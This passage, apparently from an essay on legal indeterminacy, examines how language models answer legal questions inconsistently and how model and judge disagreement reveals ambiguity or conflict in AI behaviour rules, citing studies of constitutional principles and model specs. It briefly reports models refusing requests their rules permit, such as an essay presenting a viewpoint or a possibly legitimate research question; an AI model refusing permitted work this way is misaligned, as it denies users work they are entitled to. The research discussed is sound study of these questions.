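A question counts as "unstable" whether the model splits its answers evenly or only rarely departs from its usual one. A model that gave its less common answer 5 percent of the time would have a 64 percent chance of giving both answers at least once in 20 tries. On many of their unstable questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 only rarely gave the less common answer.

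The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. This suggests that the instability didn't come mainly from gaps in the law, which should have made the models unstable on the same questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance, so a few questions may be unusually open.

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis. The answers in each pair differed only in how they weighed the arguments. In one case about free speech in business, the answer depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models produced arguments for both sides. This is some evidence for the underdetermination reading, because the expert checked the legal reasoning rather than counting answers. But Dworkin would point out that an argument can be sound at every step and still be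 weaker than the opposing one.

Stable answers were not much more informative about the law. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer every time on almost nine in ten questions, but only 53 percent of its answers agreed with the court. The models agreed with each other 70 to 79 percent of the time, so a trainer who used a panel of models instead of judges could mistake their shared tendencies for legal consensus. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme included no unanimous cases, so their results can't show whether models give less stable answers when judges disagree.

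In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, newer models given no information about the justice matched the Supreme Court majority's answer 91 percent of the time, although those cases had also divided the justices. The newer models may be better at legal reasoning, but they may also have memorized the outcomes, because the experiment used public summaries of well-known cases. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed the names in their cases to try to prevent this.

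A perfectly stable model would still hide ambiguity in the law. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses judges who have asked language models what a disputed legal term means. When a model gives one definition, it leaves out the competing readings that the parties are arguing about, and the judge may mistake a choice between them for a fact about language. In the printer's case, a model that always answered "grant" would hide the possibility that the asylum standard does not settle the case.

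### Rules for AI systems

AI developers now write open-ended standards too. In constitutional AI, developers list principles for a model to follow, and another model judges which responses comply. Those judgments become training data. If the judging models interpret a principle differently, their labels will conflict, as labels from court decisions do when judges interpret "well-founded fear" differently.

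In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five language models judged whether real chatbot responses followed each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations.

One of the rules with the least agreement required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the models' judgments differed on it in more than 85 percent of conversations. This could happen with an ordinary request for a soup recipe, because the recipe breaks the rule if a response must express that desire but follows it if the response only has to avoid expressing a contrary one.

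Judges use established principles to interpret unclear rules, and He and colleagues adapted twelve of them as instructions for the models. One instruction was to read a rule narrowly, and another was to read it broadly. In tests on five rules, the models generally agreed more when they all had the same instruction than when they had none. This shows that part of the disagreement came from different methods of interpretation. It doesn't show which method was right, so the result can't establish whether the disagreement reflects errors or rules that don't determine a single answer.

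Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement between models to find faults in the rules themselves. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and being honest about a business plan. Twelve models responded, and the researchers scored how strongly each response favoured either value. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) similarly defines a policy's ambiguity as the disagreement among people about which concrete actions comply with it.

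Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which publishes detailed rules for its models' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had three evaluator models check these five models' responses against the rules. All five broke the rules in 0.7 percent of the requests where their responses were most alike, and in 9.7 percent of those where they differed most. If five very different responses all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable response, and some of OpenAI's rules did conflict. For example, refusing a request that might be for legitimate research went against "assume best intentions", while answering it went against the safety rules.

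Comparing the responses with the rules gave Zhang and colleagues information that disagreement alone could not:

| The five responses | Evaluators' verdict | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | All break the rules | A risky question that may be for research | The rules conflict |
| Differ | All follow the rules | A request for home-made weapons for self-defence, which every model refuses but only some answer with safer ideas | The rules allow several responses |
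| Similar | All break the rules | A request for an essay against vaccines, which every model refuses although the rules say to present any viewpoint | The models share an error |

The second row fits the underdetermination reading. The third shows complete agreement on an answer that is wrong under the rules. Court data rarely allow this comparison, because no one outside the courts has an accepted way to check a ruling against the law.

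The evaluators were not a reliable check either. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48 percent of the responses it checked, and OpenAI's o3 in 36 percent. Agreement among the three evaluators was moderate (kappa = 0.42). In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the response because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science made it unreliable. Zhang and colleagues checked such conflicts and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights.

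### Rewriting the rules

Unlike a court, a developer can rewrite an unclear rule. He et al. had a language model reword five rules so that twelve simulated interpreters, all the same model with different instructions, would agree more often. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees, about 0.41 for an 11–1 split, and 1 when the interpreters divide evenly. Rewording lowered the five rules' entropy from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10.

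The new wording could also change what a rule required. One rule originally required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revised version required it not to "promote or condone" torture. The soup recipe might break the first version but clearly follows the second. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. But He and colleagues acknowledge that although their method makes judgments more consistent, it doesn't guarantee that those judgments match what the rule's author intended.

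*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked a panel of models which rules need a judgment call and which a program could check. More detailed instructions with worked examples reduced the share of contested rules by 31 percentage points for the EU's AI Act and by 20 points for US brokerage rules. Where the instructions reduced disagreement, however, they also moved the models further from the reference answers. A trainer who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the labels had improved.

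A rule's meaning can also shift when its wording stays the same. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on whether chatbot responses broke any of OpenAI's rules, which the paper simplified to a list of 57. The models judged responses against the whole list at once and against each rule separately. In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Given only the rule on regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the response broke it, but given all 57 rules, it found no violation.

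The two methods gave conflicting verdicts in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations with two rules and in 40 to 80 percent with all 57. Liao and colleagues found that the models were nearly always more lenient when they saw the full list, and worry that this could weaken rules meant to be absolute.

But the separate verdicts could be the mistaken ones. If each verdict on a harmless conversation had a 1 percent chance of wrongly marking a violation, and these mistakes were independent, 1 − 0.99⁵⁷ = 44 percent of harmless conversations would be marked as violating at least one of the 57 rules. Lawyers also have good reason to read rules together, since one provision can limit another. Liao and colleagues trained a model to bring its verdicts on the whole list into line with its separate verdicts, and they write that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. Either choice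 would make the labels more consistent, but the developer would still have to decide which verdicts were right.
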